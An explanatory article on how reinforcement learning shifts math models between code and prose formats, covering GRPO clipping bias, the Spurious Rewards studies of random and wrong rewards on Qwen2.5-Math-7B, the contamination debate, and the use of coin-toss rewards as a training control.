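The model didn't always settle on the format that was most common at the start of training. In the second row, 62% of its responses started out in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it settled on TinyGSM's. In the third row, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, yet the model settled on the other format and its accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of the training.

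They suggest that small models rely on TinyGSM's simple, predictable code, while larger ones are better able to reach correct answers in prose. Code was scored by running it, which probably helped the small models too, because the Python interpreter did the arithmetic that a model writing in prose had to do itself.

### How a less accurate format can win

Problem difficulty can distort comparisons between formats, as it can between long and short responses. If a model uses code mostly on easy problems, code can be more accurate overall even though prose works better on every problem. Training would then favour prose. Each format's accuracy can also change during training, and the 1-billion-parameter models may have improved faster in prose.

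This doesn't explain the third row, where the switch made the model worse. A common format may have an advantage there because an ordinary gradient step changes common responses more than rare ones. In a simple model that chooses among formats, each format's score changes in proportion to

$$e_i\,(p_i-\bar p)$$

where $e_i$ is its share of responses, $p_i$ is its accuracy and $\bar p$ is the average accuracy. Suppose one format has a 62% share and 30% accuracy, a second has 28% and 31%, and the remaining 10% of responses are always wrong. The first format's score rises by about 0.017 and the second's by about 0.010, so the less accurate format gains ground. With an accuracy of 35% for the second format, the order reverses. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining could have narrowed the gap in this way, though that wouldn't explain why accuracy declined again near the end of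 the run.

With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the PPO-trained model still produced some prose. Its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 held steady. Under GRPO, the stronger penalty didn't prevent one format from taking over. One GRPO run seemed to be settling on prose, then abruptly switched to TinyGSM's format, and accuracy dropped for a while before recovering.

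Formats shifted much less under expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on correct responses. Zhao and colleagues used the newest model to generate the responses but restarted the fine-tuning from the original model each round. They think these restarts slowed the shift by preventing changes from building up across rounds.

Even when a model uses only one format, its style within that format can keep narrowing. During reinforcement learning, a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into a note at the top of its code, and it settled on one style of quotation mark around that note. Python treats the two styles alike, so the choice can't have made any answer correct. It was probably a side effect of the model writing more and more in TinyGSM's typical style, a change that came with higher accuracy.

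### Rewards that ignore the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much a model could change without useful feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards. The first rewarded correct answers, as usual. The second rewarded answers that matched the original model's most common answer, the third rewarded any boxed answer, and the fourth rewarded answers that matched a chosen wrong answer. The fifth was decided by a coin toss for each response.

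Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500 and wrote Python in 65% of its responses. It had no interpreter, so it made up the code's output.

| Reward | Accuracy, step 150 | Accuracy, step 300 | Responses with code, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% | 47% |
| Most common answer | 76.4% | 76.5% | 72% |
| Any boxed answer | 71.4% | 63.2% | 93% |
| Chosen wrong answer | 73.6% | 73.5% | 86% |
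| Coin toss | 65.0% | 70.8% | 82% |

Assigning rewards by coin toss raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. In the coin-toss run, 95.6% of responses eventually contained code. With the reward for correct answers, code also became more common at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in prose.

Before training, 60.9% of this model's responses with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35%, but 28% fits the overall score.) When Shao and colleagues made the model begin its responses with a sentence announcing a Python solution, its score rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 8.2%.

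Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld reward from any response containing Python, the boxed-answer reward no longer helped, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH500. They suggest that training also reduced other faults, such as repetition. The starting score was also easy to improve, since an irrelevant prompt raised it by 19.4%, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

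The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses, and those responses were right 39.9% of the time, against 61.5% for prose. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared rewards on this model. On one test, its measure of code use fell from 89.1 to 12.4 with correct-answer rewards but rose to 94.2 with random ones, which is good evidence that rewarding correct answers drove the decline. Rewarding wrong labels also cut code use, to 28.1, perhaps because matching a plausible wrong answer still takes mostly sound reasoning. Code use also declined in Wu's runs, which used a smaller model from the same family, and the cause may be the same.

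### How clipping could amplify a habit

When a coin toss decides the reward, the advantage is independent of the response and averages zero, so the expected update is also zero as long as nothing is clipped. Most of the rewarded responses may have been correct, but that doesn't explain the coin-toss result, because most of the penalised ones would have been correct too and the two effects cancel.

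Clipping changes this after the first update from a batch. In these runs, the model generated 1,024 responses at a time and made eight updates from them, so later updates used probabilities that had already moved. Once a token's ratio $\rho$ passes the upper clipping limit, $1+\varepsilon$, only the downward pushes remain. Below the lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, only the upward ones do. On average, the push on the ratio is therefore

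$$\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is half the average size of the advantage, or about 0.48 for 16 responses and a fair coin.

As described so far, clipping only returns tokens to their earlier probabilities. The bias arises because some tokens reach the limits more easily than others. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with a probability of 0.02 can pass either limit, the upper at 0.024 or the lower at 0.016.

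The rare token's score also has to move further to pass one limit than the other. It must rise by 0.19 to pass the upper limit but fall by 0.23 to pass the lower one, so random movements trigger the downward correction more often. Over many updates, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and habits made of likely tokens, such as opening with Python, can spread.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated this effect in a problem with no language model, where a policy chose between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO moved the policy towards whichever option had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, which has no clipping, had no such bias.

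### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues disabled clipping by removing it from the code, enlarging each update to cover the whole batch, or generating smaller batches. The last two methods leave one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Over 650 steps, code use and accuracy rose together only in the run with clipping. The average probability of the model's tokens also rose with clipping and stayed about level without it.

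The comparison is imperfect because adjusting the batches also meant an eighth as many updates, which gave those runs less opportunity to change. When Shao and colleagues simply removed clipping and repeated the run with other random seeds, results varied enormously, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their abstract, in June 2025, but named clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

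*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the role of clipping. Its runs used the same main settings, and they often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by the paper's calculation, the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it seems, because it compares the sizes of the two parts of the update but ignores their directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction with each update and mostly cancels out. If the correction were 17 times smaller but always pointed the same way, its total would match that of the unclipped part after about $17^2$, or 290, updates. A run of 300 steps has 2,400 updates. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping account, since accuracy often rose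 without clipping.

The same experiments do support the narrower claim that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, since entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same tendency in several model families and attributes the gains from random rewards to it. But less variety improves accuracy only if the model's most common patterns lead to correct answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accuracy fluctuated without much improvement when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on harder AIME problems with random rewards.

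Results from Oertell and colleagues also suggest instability. With random rewards, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on one seed and lowered it on another. Two methods that follow the expected reward more closely, RLOO and REBEL, left accuracy flat.

### Other models and familiar questions

Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards on several models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, but accuracy usually stayed level or fell. Most of these models never wrote code, so training had no coding habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its prose responses.

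*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, the leaking of test questions into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers brought consistent gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that a distilled Llama model also improved under random rewards. Without clipping, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at about step 150. But the paper acknowledges that both its base model and its teacher were contaminated on MATH500, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation.

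The paper proposes instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. It measures damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but didn't. For $n$ correct responses out of $G$, the average damage is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This equals the total that the correct responses would have received under accurate rewards, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average. A strong model loses less because its signal was smaller to begin with. That could explain why its accuracy is steadier, but not why it rises.

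*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination casts more doubt on the accuracy gains than on the growth in code. Still, the habit of using code may depend on recognising a question, since Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code when they retold familiar questions as different stories.

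### Random rewards as a control

In a coin-toss run, correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to be rewarded, so changes in the model's format, length or language can't be due to correctness. The token limit can't influence them through the reward either, because truncated and finished responses are also equally likely to be rewarded. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control.

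Repeating the run with several random seeds helps separate the remaining causes, the loss and sampling noise, because only the loss should move code use in the same direction each time.

Using coin-toss rewards can also hide effects of the loss. For example, length normalisation no longer affects average length when rewards are random, because the rewarded and penalised responses then have the same spread of lengths on average. A flat length curve in such a run would not rule out length normalisation as a cause of length changes in ordinary training.

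Coin-toss rewards may make other effects look larger than they would on a real plateau. With a fair coin and 16 responses per group, all the responses get the same reward in only about one group in 33,000. If a model solves every problem 95% of the time, this happens in 44% of groups, and those groups add nothing to the policy gradient. Coin-toss rewards therefore change the model more and give clipping more to act on.

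The starting model matters too. Shao and colleagues found that nearly all the rewards they tested did very little to improve accuracy in models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Tracking the format of those models' responses under random rewards, over several seeds, would show how much the loss and sampling noise can change formatting once accuracy has levelled off.
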